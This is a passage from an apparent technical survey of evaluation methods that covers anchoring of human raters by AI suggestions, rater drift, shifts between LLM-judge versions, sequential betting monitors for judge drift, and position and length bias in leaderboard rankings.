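The scores in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment are ambiguous in the same way. GPT-4's 0.79 is probably too high, but its 0.47 may be too low, because people who check 20 labels for every excerpt will miss some.

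To measure the total effect of seeing the system's answers on raters' labels, an evaluator can have a second group label the same items without seeing those answers. To find out how much of that effect is corrected mistakes and how much is new errors, the evaluator also needs independent experts to label the items on which the two groups differ.

The choice of expert labels can considerably change how much people appear to over-rely on an AI. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people labelled medical images with an AI's help. They wrongly followed the AI 15.6 percent of the time when judged by the original labels of 50 images, but 7.8 percent when judged by independent radiologist labels on the 27 unambiguous images. The new labels turned 101 apparent cases of over-reliance into correct decisions and 51 apparently correct decisions into over-reliance. The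 net change of 50 in 1,377 decisions explains only 3.6 points of the drop. The rest came from leaving out the other 23 images.

An evaluator can use **deliberately wrong suggestions** to measure the harmful part of the shift directly. The evaluator attaches wrong labels to some items with known answers and counts how many the reviewers leave in place. If reviewers keep 50 of 100 planted errors, and blind raters make the same mistake on 10 of those 100 items, the suggestions raise the error rate by 40 percentage points. To measure how often suggestions correct mistakes, the evaluator can attach correct labels to items that blind raters often get wrong and make the same comparison. The planted errors must be as plausible as the model's real ones, because reviewers catch obvious mistakes more easily.

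In a third design, raters see the suggestion only after recording a first judgment. Gao and colleagues did this to limit anchoring. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where the annotator and the LLM disagreed and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. If the project stores both judgments, the first can serve as a blind reference, and experts can check each change.

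Reviewing only the labels on which the rater and the model disagree also introduces bias. With yes-or-no labels, any label that changes must change to the model's answer, and reviewers never see the errors that the rater and the model share. Gao and colleagues also audited randomly chosen labels, which can catch some of these shared errors.

In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about 50 percent longer to label the emotions in texts when they could not see an LLM's labels, and their agreement with the LLM fell only slightly. The researchers therefore went back to showing the labels. But the first comparison covered just 40 texts, and the annotators did the blind round second, after they had seen how the LLM labelled.

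A project can limit the extra time by labelling only a random sample blind. If blind labels take 50 percent longer, labelling a fifth of the items blind adds 10 percent to the total time. Other people also have to review the sampled items with suggestions, to measure how much the suggestions shift the labels. The evaluator can then correct the model's score by the average difference between the blind and assisted labels on that sample, as in prediction-powered inference. This corrects for anchoring but not for what the blind raters themselves miss.

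Annotators in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) corrected fewer errors when they had to supply the right label for each suggestion they rejected. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Requiring equal effort to accept or reject a label would at least remove this incentive to agree. Explanations may make the bias worse. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people who saw an LLM's explanations agreed with its labels more than people who did not. The study recommends steps that force users to think before accepting an answer.

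### What users expect of a model

Raters who see no suggested label may still know which model they are rating. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's reputation affects users' ratings of it. Each of 162 participants used one of six models, three from the GPT family and three from the Claude family. The strongest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. An introductory page gave a name, a release year and capability scores. The page was accurate for a third of participants. It described a stronger model from the same family for another third (the "oversold" group) and a weaker one for the rest (the "undersold" group). Participants then worked with their model to recreate an image, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms.

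Before using the model, the oversold group rated its usefulness and ease of use at 4.21 out of 5, and the undersold group at 3.96, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. The groups rated its intelligence at 5.46 and 4.79 out of 7, respectively, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. After the three tasks, both gaps had narrowed but not closed.

Morabito and colleagues attribute the early gap to the introductory page, but their description of the procedure lists the first ratings before that page. If this was the actual order, the page can't have caused the gap.

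GPT-5, acting as the judge, scored the finished work 0.44 standard deviations higher for each step up in the real model's strength. The effect of the description was 0.14 and not statistically significant (p = 0.28). These figures imply a 95 percent interval of about −0.1 to 0.4, so the study does not rule out a modest effect of the description on quality.

Changes in participants' ratings were barely related to the quality of their work (standardised coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11 on the two scales). They were more closely related to whether participants felt the model had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50). The second link may be inflated, because participants reported both measures themselves and someone in a good mood might give higher answers to each.

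Hiding the model's name and advertised scores would remove rating differences caused by its reputation. The blinding should start before the conversation, because raters who learn the name first may produce a different conversation to rate. Expectations changed how people used the model on the acronym task, where the oversold group sent more and shorter messages, while the undersold group built on the model's ideas more often.

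Blinding fails if users can recognise the model from its style, which is the main way reputation could still affect the blind votes on Chatbot Arena. Morabito and colleagues argue that such preference data partly measure expectations, but each of their participants rated only one model and knew its supposed name, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in blind comparisons. Where blinding is impractical, as with ratings inside a finished product, Morabito and colleagues suggest asking users beforehand what they expect and adjusting the ratings for their answers.

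## Telling a changed grader from a changed system

Human raters' standards can also change during a job, even if nobody shows them a suggestion or a model's name. If a product's ratings fall between March and June, the product may have gotten worse or the raters may have become stricter. A change in an LLM judge's scores is just as ambiguous when its vendor has released a new version in the meantime.

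### How human raters drift

Fatigue and practice change raters gradually, while contrast can shift their judgment from one answer to the next, so a mediocre answer may look worse after an excellent one.

Studies of examination marking mostly find small average changes in severity. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report from the University of Bristol, compared markers of a national English writing test with an expert panel at several points. On the shorter of two tasks, new markers started 0.9 of a mark too severe and experienced markers started 0.4 too severe. By the fifth check, the new markers had become half a mark more lenient and the experienced markers a quarter of a mark, which brought both groups closer to the panel. Most other changes were not statistically significant. But the markers knew they could lose their jobs over poor results on these checks, so they may have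 been more careful than usual.

In a multi-year study of a large US testing programme, accumulated drift moved scaled scores by less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points (Measurement Inc., *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*).

Averages can hide changes in individual raters. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) found that novices, experienced raters and team leaders changed in similar ways over time, but that individual raters' accuracy varied significantly between occasions. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) found that raters of a Californian exam drifted toward the group's mean severity. Average severity hardly changes in that case, but a severe rater would give the same answer a lower score in the first week than in the last.

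One person's drift matters more in a small annotation project. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled rhetorical contrasts in research papers. One of them labelled 5.6 percent of the items from 2026 papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second, which they did on a different day. The rate showed no trend within either batch. Each annotator also saw 80 hidden repeats, and on these this annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it. Two changes are too few to confirm a shift, but a rise of 4.4 points would have changed only three or four labels even if every repeat had spanned both days. The items came in random order, so drift should have affected all groups of papers alike, which makes comparisons between groups more reliable than the overall rate.

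A rater's standard can also depend on how common failures are. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people dots ranging from blue to purple. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple ones blue. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical requests. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned participants about it and paid them to resist it.

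This effect could hide part of a product's improvement. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are harmful and another 100 are borderline but acceptable. Raters flag all the harmful ones and 10 of the borderline ones, a rate of 21 percent. An update cuts the harmful answers to 50, and raters start to flag 50 of the borderline ones because they now see so few harmful ones. The measured rate falls by 11 points, to 10 percent, but the true rate of harmful answers has fallen by 15.

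Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) describe a large body of research, mostly on visual search, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. An evaluator therefore can't correct for prevalence by assuming which way it biases the grader.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that projects often check raters' work by mixing in items with known answers, and that the frequency of these items affects how common the rare class seems. If 5 percent of the real items are harmful, and one item in five is a check with a 50 percent chance of being harmful, 14 percent of the items raters see are harmful. Because all the raters see this higher rate, their errors can become correlated.

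### Rasch models that allow for time and order

The basic many-facet Rasch model gives each rater one severity for the whole job. The simplest extension estimates a separate severity for each period, as Hoskens and Wilson did for five successive periods. The periods must be linked, just as shared answers link raters. Mixing old and new answers in random order links them, because the raters then score both under the same standard.

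The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* describes changes within a rater's sequence of answers. Leaving out the differences between rubric criteria, the model is roughly:

log-odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores = discrimination × (answer quality − severity − local bias − threshold)

The local bias is the rater's extra severity toward a particular answer, and it can depend on the quality of the previous answer. For example, a rater might be 0.4 logits more severe after an answer of quality 2 and 0.4 logits more lenient after one of quality −2. If the order is random, this affects all systems about equally. But if a spreadsheet always lists a weak system's answer just after a strong system's, the rater will consistently grade the weak system more severely.

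A rater's discrimination, or how sharply they separate good answers from bad, can change gradually over the sequence. If it falls as the rater tires, strong answers tend to score lower than before and weak ones higher. A good system may then appear to get worse and a bad one to improve, even though the rater's severity hasn't changed.

The model's main application is to smell ratings, for which the researchers had a record of the order. An annotation project can't estimate either effect later unless it saves the order in which each person rated the answers.

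### How LLM judges change

An LLM judge's scores can change suddenly when the vendor replaces the model, someone edits the prompt, or the provider alters the software or hardware that runs it. Fatigue doesn't affect the scores, and neither does the previous answer if each request is separate.

Specifying a model by name prevents only some of these changes. Sunkavalli notes that several vendors' model names are aliases that can later point to a different model. In the essay audit, every judge rescored the same 12 essays at the start, at the day boundary and at the end of data collection. Twelve essays can reveal a large shift, such as the audit's largest version change, 133 points, but not a small one. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) also checked the fingerprint, a code identifying the provider's configuration, on every call to its main judge. It warns that without a fingerprint, even a fixed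 model name does not rule out an unannounced change.

A newer version of a grader model is not necessarily a better judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a preprint from July 2026, compared judgments from four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 with human labels. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only two showed a reliable gain, and both came from moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 4-billion-parameter one. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading answer pairs, that change raised accuracy from 46 to 62 percent. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

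Replacing a judge with an equally accurate one can still change a system's score. Suppose each judge is wrong on 15 percent of pairs. If the old judge's errors all favour the system and the new judge's errors all count against it, the system's win rate falls by 30 points.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured changes in scores instead of accuracy. They had old and new versions of several judges score the same machine-learning research proposals, including 48 reference items and a larger pool. These are the changes in the mean score, in standard deviations:

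| Version change | Reference items | Larger pool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter |

As in the essay audit, the direction varies. The mean can also fail to reveal the main problem, as when Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals in the pool the same score. It wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, and its lists of defects distinguished good proposals from flawed ones, so someone who read only its explanations would not have noticed the problem. The same version gave useful scores on code reviews.

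The new Gemma version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals but 0.43 more lenient on the strongest, so no single offset can correct the change. Updating the three open-weight models also replaced between 37 and 59 percent of the proposals ranked in the top 30 percent. Some of this turnover is noise, because rescoring with the same version also changes the ranking. Zhang and Yang estimate that the new versions added 12 percentage points to the turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

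They recommend a test of about 200 calls on items of known quality before adopting a new judge:

1. If more than half the scores have the same value, or the judge barely separates good items from flawed ones, don't use it.
2. If the old and new versions rank the items less consistently than either version does when repeated, rescore the old answers with the new judge or keep the old one.
3. If mainly the level has changed, calibrate the new scores.

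Zhang and Yang formalised the thresholds after they had seen some of the data. They then applied them unchanged to GPT and to a pair of DeepSeek models, and the recommendation in both cases was to calibrate. For GPT, 33 percent of pool verdicts crossed the pass mark before calibration on the reference items and 19 percent did afterwards, so calibration removed less than half of the disagreement.

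### Subtracting the judge's change

Suppose a product's average score falls from 72 to 66 in the month when the judge's vendor releases an update. The evaluator also keeps a fixed reference set of old answers with frozen human labels, and the judge's average score on that set falls from 70 to 65. The reference answers are the same as before, so the judge must have become 5 points stricter on them. If it also became 5 points stricter on the product's answers, the product has declined by only 1 point:

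product's change = (66 − 72) − (65 − 70) = −1

The human labels cancel out of this calculation, but they show whether the new judge is an improvement. If they average 64, the old judge was 6 points too lenient on the reference set and the new one is 1 point too lenient.

With a small reference set, the estimate of the judge's change is uncertain. If that change varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 10 points, 200 items estimate the average change to within about 1.4 points. The remaining 1 point attributed to the product could then easily be zero, even before counting the uncertainty in the product's own scores.

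The assumption that the judge changed equally on both sets can matter more. GPT's shift on the pool was about 1.6 times its shift on the reference items. At that ratio, the judge would have become about 8 points stricter on the product's answers, and the product would have improved by 2 points. At Gemma's ratio of about 0.37, the judge would have become about 2 points stricter, and the product would have declined by 4 points. These ratios are only a rough guide, because Zhang and Yang measured each shift in standard deviations of its own set, and Gemma's two estimates are too uncertain to show that its shifts differed.

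If the old judge is still available, the evaluator can avoid the assumption by scoring a sample of current answers with both versions. If the vendor has withdrawn the old judge, the new one can rescore the product's saved answers from last month. If those answers now average 67, the product has declined by 1 point by the new judge's scores.

Examination boards have long used similar checks, which they call trend scoring. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, warn that the way old answers are selected can make a grader appear to drift. For example, suppose half of all answers deserve to pass, and a grader makes random errors on 10 percent of them each time. The reference set contains 80 answers that the grader passed and 20 that it failed. Because some of the original passes were errors, the grader will pass only about 69 of the 100 the second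 time, and will appear stricter even though it has not changed.

Donoghue and Sgammato avoid this by comparing the new scores with a second set of scores from the original occasion, separately for each original score. In their simulations, only this kind of comparison was effective. With an LLM judge, an evaluator can choose the items first, then have the old version score them all again and use these fresh scores as the baseline.

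### Two monitors in *Who Drifted*

A monthly comparison may be too slow for a product that handles thousands of conversations a day. *Who Drifted*, a single-author preprint from June 2026, describes a method that checks for changes continually. It uses two monitors:

- **The main monitor** watches the product. A cheap LLM judge scores every answer and a stronger one scores a random 30 percent, and the method combines them as in prediction-powered inference. The monitor looks for a fall of more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, separately for each topic and rubric criterion.
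- **The reference monitor** watches the strong judge. After every fifth product answer, the judge rescores one of 200 reference items, and the monitor tests whether the average gap between judge and human scores has moved from its starting value.

Both monitors measure evidence as winnings from a series of bets. The reference monitor starts with a wealth of 1. To test whether the judge has become stricter, it multiplies that wealth after each reference item by

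1 + stake × (starting gap − new gap)

Here the gap is (judge's score − human score + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. If the judge hasn't changed, the new gap equals the starting gap on average, so the bet is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. If the judge's scores fall by 0.2, the gap falls by 0.1. With a stake of 0.5, each item then multiplies the wealth by about 1.05, so without noise the wealth reaches 100 after 95 items. The monitor can adjust the stake as it goes, but only based on past items.

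Ville's inequality, a 1939 theorem, limits how often a fair game produces large winnings. A player who starts with a wealth of 1 has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100, however long the game lasts. An evaluator can therefore check the player's wealth after every item without raising the risk of a false alarm. Five rubric criteria and two directions (stricter and more lenient) make ten games, so the chance that wealth in any of them ever reaches 100 by luck is at most 10 percent.

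An ordinary significance test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when run once, at a time fixed in advance. Repeating it after every item creates many more chances for a false alarm. *Who Drifted* tried a rolling z-test, which repeatedly compares a window of recent gaps with the starting value. The test raised false alarms on 75 percent of the stable streams of chatbot answers and 67 percent of the stable streams of summaries. The betting method did so on 3 percent of each. A more careful classical method kept false alarms on the chatbot answers to 8 percent, but it detected a subtle change of judge only 8 percent of the time.

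### The guard window

A stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, so the main monitor may raise an alarm when only the judge has changed. After such an alarm, the method therefore waits for a set number of answers, called the guard window, before it attributes the alarm to the product. The verdict is "judge" if the reference monitor raises an alarm before the main one or within the guard window after it, and "system" otherwise.

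In one run, the judge's prompt was made stricter from answer 300. The reference monitor raised an alarm at answer 735 and the main monitor at answer 1,098, so the method correctly attributed the change to the judge. If the main monitor had raised its alarm first, by more than the guard window, the method would have wrongly attributed the change to the product.

The reference monitor therefore has to react before the main monitor, or at most one guard window after it. With 50 reference items and one rescoring per 20 product answers, the method wrongly attributed a large simulated change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers. With 200 items and one rescoring per five answers, it never made this mistake. Having the strong judge score more of the product's answers makes this mistake more likely, because the main monitor then reacts sooner to the judge's change.

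The real test was a prompt that told the judge to score more strictly. This table shows how often the method wrongly blamed the product, out of 120 runs per dataset:

| Guard window, in product answers | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 | 5 |
| 150 | 18 | 1 |
| 300 | 10 | 0 |

With the longest window, 110 of the 120 verdicts on chatbot answers were correct by the preprint's definition. That definition counts "judge" as the right verdict even when the product had also got worse, as it had in half of the runs. When only the judge had changed, the method was right in 57 of 60 runs. The prompt lowered scores more for summaries than for chatbot answers, which helped the reference monitor react sooner.

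*Who Drifted* also replaced its judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The method attributed the change to the judge in 60 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. The preprint's comparison with other detectors gives a detection rate of 97 percent, so two of the 60 alarms on chatbot answers apparently came before the change. With 50 reference items and one rescoring per 20 answers, the method detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs. It never attributed this change to the product, but that is a weak test because the main monitor only reacts to falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them.

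The 60 runs are random streams drawn from the same 1,498 items with the same change of judge, so they show how reliably the method detects that one change, not how it would handle different updates. The method took a median of 498 product answers to detect the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The main monitor detected a real decline in the product in 41 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 56 of 60 on summaries. The whole arrangement cost about 64 percent as much as having the strong judge score every answer.

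The experiments reused stored scores, so the starting gap was known exactly. A live judge's scores can vary between runs, so an evaluator would need to average several runs to estimate the starting gap. Otherwise the monitor may eventually flag an error in that estimate as a change in the judge.

### When the reference set misleads

An unchanged judge can become less accurate when the answers it scores change. *PromptOps* (2026) includes this in its definition of judge drift. Suppose a travel assistant starts to attract coding questions, and its judge is 10 points too lenient about code. Once coding makes up 30 percent of the traffic, this leniency adds 3 points to the average score. A reference set of only travel answers will correctly show that the judge hasn't changed, but it won't reveal the false gain. To detect that, the evaluator needs human labels on a sample of current answers.

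A real change in the judge may also affect only one topic. The reference monitor in *Who Drifted* pools all topics, which makes such a change harder to detect. A separate monitor for each topic would need more reference items.

Reference items can also leak into a judge's training data. The new judge might then match the human labels on those items without changing in the same way on other answers, so subtracting the change measured on them would distort the product's score. Zhang and Yang found that the newer Qwen judge recognised 29 percent of their proposals and the older one recognised 12 percent. The difference between versions was 0.155 standard deviations larger on recognised proposals. But those proposals were older and had better reviews, so recognition may not be the cause. Recognising a proposal also doesn't prove that the judge trained on it.

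Keeping the set private reduces this risk, although rescoring through a vendor's service still sends the items to the vendor. An evaluator could hold back a random half of the set and use it only when the judge changes version. A much larger shift on the frequently used half would suggest a leak. Leakage into the product's training data matters less, because the reference answers are frozen and the product never regenerates them.

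Changes in the product and the judge are harder to separate when they happen at the same time. If both monitors raise alarms within the guard window, the verdict is "judge" even if the product has also declined, so the product's score is unreliable until someone recalibrates the judge. Rescoring saved answers from before and after the alarm with one version of the judge can then reveal a decline in the product. A judge that becomes more lenient is more dangerous because it can hide a decline completely. If the product gets 5 points worse while the judge becomes 5 points more lenient, the average score stays the same and only the reference monitor can raise an alarm. Releasing product and judge updates at different times makes both changes easier to measure.

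Sometimes the grading standard should change. A company might decide that answers about chest pain must tell the user to seek urgent care, which its old rubric did not require. A judge using the new rubric will disagree with the frozen labels, and the reference monitor will report a change that the company wanted. *Who Drifted* recommends relabelling the reference set from time to time to match the current standard.

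Relabelling can carry any drift in the raters' judgment into the new reference labels. For instance, after months of seeing few harmful answers, they may have broadened their idea of harm. To separate this drift from the intended change, the evaluator can have the same raters label a sample under both rubrics, in mixed order. If the sample's old labels averaged 70, and the raters' new labels average 67 under the old rubric and 61 under the new one, 3 points of the fall come from the raters' drift and 6 from the new rubric.

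## Effects on benchmark scores and rankings

A leaderboard compares systems with each other, so a grader's bias changes the ranking only if it affects some systems more than others:

measured gap = true gap + (grader's bias on A − grader's bias on B)

Suppose system A deserves 74 points and system B deserves 70. A grader that takes 5 points off every answer gives them 69 and 65, and A still leads by 4. If the grader instead takes 8 points off A's answers because they are short, but only 2 off B's, the scores are 66 and 68, and B leads by 2.

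### When a constant bias cancels

A constant bias cancels from a comparison of averages if one unchanged grader scores both systems. (Sunkavalli's essay study found no clear effect of severity on rankings either, though it ranked judges and not the systems being assessed.)

A grader that is equally severe on every answer can reverse a ranking by pass rate without changing the differences between average scores. Suppose every answer from A deserves 68 points, while half of B's deserve 50 and half deserve 90. With a pass mark of 65, A passes every time and B passes half the time. If the grader is 5 points too severe, A gets 63 on every answer and never passes, while B still passes half the time. B's average is 2 points higher than A's in both cases.

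The bias also returns when different graders scored different entries, for instance because a leaderboard changed its judge without rescoring the old entries.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a change in how Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks AI agents by how reliably they use the command line. Arena had used simple rules to decide whether a failed command was the agent's mistake, but these counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some real errors. On 12 October 2026, Arena replaced the rules with an LLM judge and began to count failures per command. The old score had measured how quickly an agent recovered from an error, so an agent that made no errors got no credit. Many models' scores shifted. Arena promised to publish past scores recalculated with the new method, which are needed to tell whether a score changed because of the agent or the grading.

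### The order of the answers

In pairwise comparison, a judge that favours one position gives an advantage to the system placed there. If a script always put the new system in that position, the new system would rank ahead of an equally good rival.

The usual check is a swap test, which shows the judge each pair in both orders. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, ran one on 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same list of requirements, so the right verdict was a tie both times. These are the numbers of pairs with each result:

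| Judge | Same answer won twice | Same position won twice | Tie in one order only | Tie in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

Llama and Qwen2.5 14B declared a winner in nearly every comparison, but for different reasons. Llama's verdicts depended almost entirely on the order of the answers. Qwen2.5 14B chose the same answer in both orders in 27 pairs. Something other than the listed requirements must have caused this preference, and swapping the order doesn't remove it. The pairs came from only ten synthetic tasks, so the exact proportions may not apply elsewhere.

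An even simpler test is to show the judge the same answer twice, so that any verdict other than a tie is a mistake. Usami and colleagues call such mistakes dark current, after the small current that a light sensor produces in darkness. Most of their judges passed. On 102 answers from the benchmark RewardBench 2, two Qwen judges returned a tie every time under each of two prompts, though a perfect result on 102 answers is still compatible with an error rate of up to 2.9 percent. Another judge, gpt-oss-120b, picked a winner in two cases under one prompt and in none under the other.

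But a judge can pass this test and still have a severe position bias. Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical text, although position decided 58 of its 60 verdicts on different answers of equal quality. It presumably recognised the duplicates. (It also picked a winner in all 80 pairs of blank answers, which matters if a system sometimes returns nothing.)

Passing a test on identical answers does not show that a judge can recognise the better of two different answers. Qwen2.5 32B made no mistakes on identical answers under either of two prompts. With the stricter prompt, however, it chose the answer that RewardBench 2 labels as better in 59 percent of pairs, down from 82 percent, mostly because it declared more ties.

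### What remains after swapping

Showing every pair of answers in both orders keeps position bias from favouring either system, but it also makes the systems look more alike than they are. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90 percent of the time, and an unbiased judge would prefer system A to system B in 62 percent of comparisons. The biased judge picks A about 94 percent of the time when A comes first and 15 percent when it comes second. The average is about 55 percent, so most of A's lead has disappeared.

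Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, work out the size of this effect for the Bradley-Terry model, which many leaderboards use to turn wins into scores. In its basic form, the log-odds that A beats B equal A's score minus B's score. If D is the share of wins for the first position minus the share for the second when the answers are equally good, swapping leaves a fraction of about

1 − D²

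of a small gap in log-odds. In the example, D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so 36 percent of the gap remains.

When there is only one judge, position bias does not change the ranking as long as every system is compared with every other equally often in both orders. It matters when a leaderboard combines several judges, because some models estimate each judge's discrimination (which Liu and colleagues call sensitivity) and give more weight to judges with higher discrimination. In these models, a judge with a strong position bias appears unable to tell good answers from bad, so it may be given less weight or removed from the panel.

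OSCAR estimates the position bias instead of averaging over it:

log-odds that the first answer wins = discrimination × (first system's score − second system's score) + position effect + length effect + family effect

Each judge has its own discrimination parameter and its own values for the three effects. The length effect depends on how much longer the first answer is than the second, and the family effect accounts for a judge favouring its own answers or those of related models.

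Liu and colleagues tested the formula on 65,208 published verdicts from four datasets. In the dataset they studied most closely, Llama 4 Scout's discrimination rose from 0.36 to 0.67 once they accounted for position. Across 15 judges, the size of these changes closely followed 1 − D² (the logarithms had a correlation of 0.99). They left out three judges for which the comparison was undefined or zero, including one that had picked the first answer in more than 99 percent of swapped pairs.

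Adding position to the model reduced its log loss on new verdicts by 14 to 23 percent, while adding length alone reduced it by 1 percent or less. Log loss is a measure of prediction error that penalises confident mistakes most. On three of the four datasets, adding position also changed which three judges appeared least discriminating.

Adjusting for position also changed one leaderboard, MT-Bench. The model without the adjustment ranked claude-v1 first, while OSCAR ranked GPT-4 first and matched the order from 1,689 human votes on all six systems. This is weak evidence by itself, because only two neighbouring systems swapped places. The adjusted scores predicted individual human votes slightly better than the unadjusted ones (log loss 0.560 versus 0.569), and the 95 percent interval for the improvement excluded zero.

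In simulations with position, length and family effects, a model that ignored these effects produced 95 percent intervals that contained the true win probability 55 percent of the time with 1,000 verdicts. With 10,000 verdicts, this fell to 36 percent because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. OSCAR, which models these effects, produced intervals that contained the true value about 95 percent of the time. However, the simulated verdicts had the same kinds of bias that OSCAR models, and real judges may have others.

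The family effect can't always be identified from the verdicts. Suppose there are two developers, each with one judge and one competing system, and both judges divide their votes equally between the systems. This could happen because the systems are equally good and the judges are fair, or because the first system is better but the first judge is biased against its own developer's system and the second judge is biased toward its own developer's. Adding a judge from a third developer can distinguish between these cases if that judge has no bias toward either system.

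### Length and style

Length bias doesn't cancel out when one system habitually writes longer answers than another, and changing the order in which graders see the answers doesn't remove it. The usual correction adds the difference in length as a variable in the regression that produces the scores.

An early example was length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues published in 2024. In AlpacaEval, an LLM judge compares each system's answers with those of a baseline model. The length-controlled version fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the system, the instruction and the difference in length. It then reports the win rate the regression predicts when that difference is zero.

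Chatbot Arena, where the graders are human users, introduced a similar correction in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley-Terry model: length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. In simplified form:

log-odds that A wins = A's score − B's score + length effect × length difference + formatting effects

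The length difference is (A's length − B's length)/(A's length + B's length). Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process) differ by 0.02, but answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The regression can estimate the length effect because the relative lengths of the same two models' answers vary from prompt to prompt. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer, the estimated length effect is larger.

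Suppose A's answers are always twice as long as B's, and A wins 60 percent of the votes. If votes on other models give a length effect of 0.9, length contributes 0.9 × 0.33, or 0.3, to A's log-odds of 0.41. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53 percent.

Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. Controlling for all four moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama 3.1 405B reached third.

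A later version, described in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, also controls for the number of emojis and for five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for how long an answer takes to load. In February 2026, Arena released *Arena-Rank*, the software that computes its rankings, with a worked example of the style-controlled leaderboard.

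The newest corrections deal with how Arena collects votes. Since March 2026, the site has turned 10 percent of ordinary chats with one model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. When Arena began to count these votes on 12 May, it reported that users favoured the answer on the left and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry regression on four of its leaderboards.

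Part of the company effect may reflect better replies rather than favouritism, because a model may continue a conversation better when a related model wrote the earlier replies. Removing that advantage makes sense for a general ranking, but it would underrate the model for someone who uses a single company's products.

### When length is part of quality

The same objection applies more strongly to length. An answer may be long because it explains each step, covers an exception or includes the code the user asked for. If such answers win because they are better, the regression attributes part of their merit to length and then removes that part from the model's score.

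Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a model that reasons step by step, which makes its answers both longer and more often correct. Votes alone are not enough to tell whether users rewarded the length or the reasoning, because the two occur together. Adding a measure of correctness to the regression could separate them, but other unmeasured differences might remain.

A controlled experiment can change an answer's length while keeping the rest of it fixed. Suppose longer answers win 60 percent of ordinary votes. A researcher takes 20,000 answers, adds filler to a randomly chosen half, and has users compare each answer with a rival's. If the untouched answers win 50 percent of the time and the padded ones 52 percent, the filler raised the win rate by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Most of the advantage of longer answers in ordinary votes would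 then have to come from something other than length itself. The researcher could add useful detail of the same length to a third group of answers to measure how much users reward content.

The result would still apply only to the kind of text the researcher added, since users may dislike obvious filler but be impressed by fluent repetition. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

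In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and LLMs compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. This suggests that graders value length as more than a sign of accuracy. But a very short answer may leave out something the user needs, so part of the penalty could be deserved.

Experiments cannot determine whether a feature should count toward a score. If users find headings and lists helpful, these should count in a ranking of products but not in one of factual knowledge. Publishing rankings both with and without a control for such features at least shows which positions depend on that choice.

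### Modelling the difference between LLM judges and people

Length control on AlpacaEval assumes that LLM judges overvalue long answers. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, tested this and other possible differences with a model called Bridge:

judge's score = scale × human score + (effect 1 × feature 1) + (effect 2 × feature 2) + …

The features can be anything measurable in an answer, such as its length, its sentiment or the amount of bold text. A positive effect means the judge gives a feature more credit than people do. A scale above 1 stretches the human score, and one below 1 compresses it.

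Both scores are hidden quantities, and the method recovers them in three steps:

1. Find the probability that the judge gives each possible verdict, either from the probabilities the model assigns to its output or by asking it 50 times.
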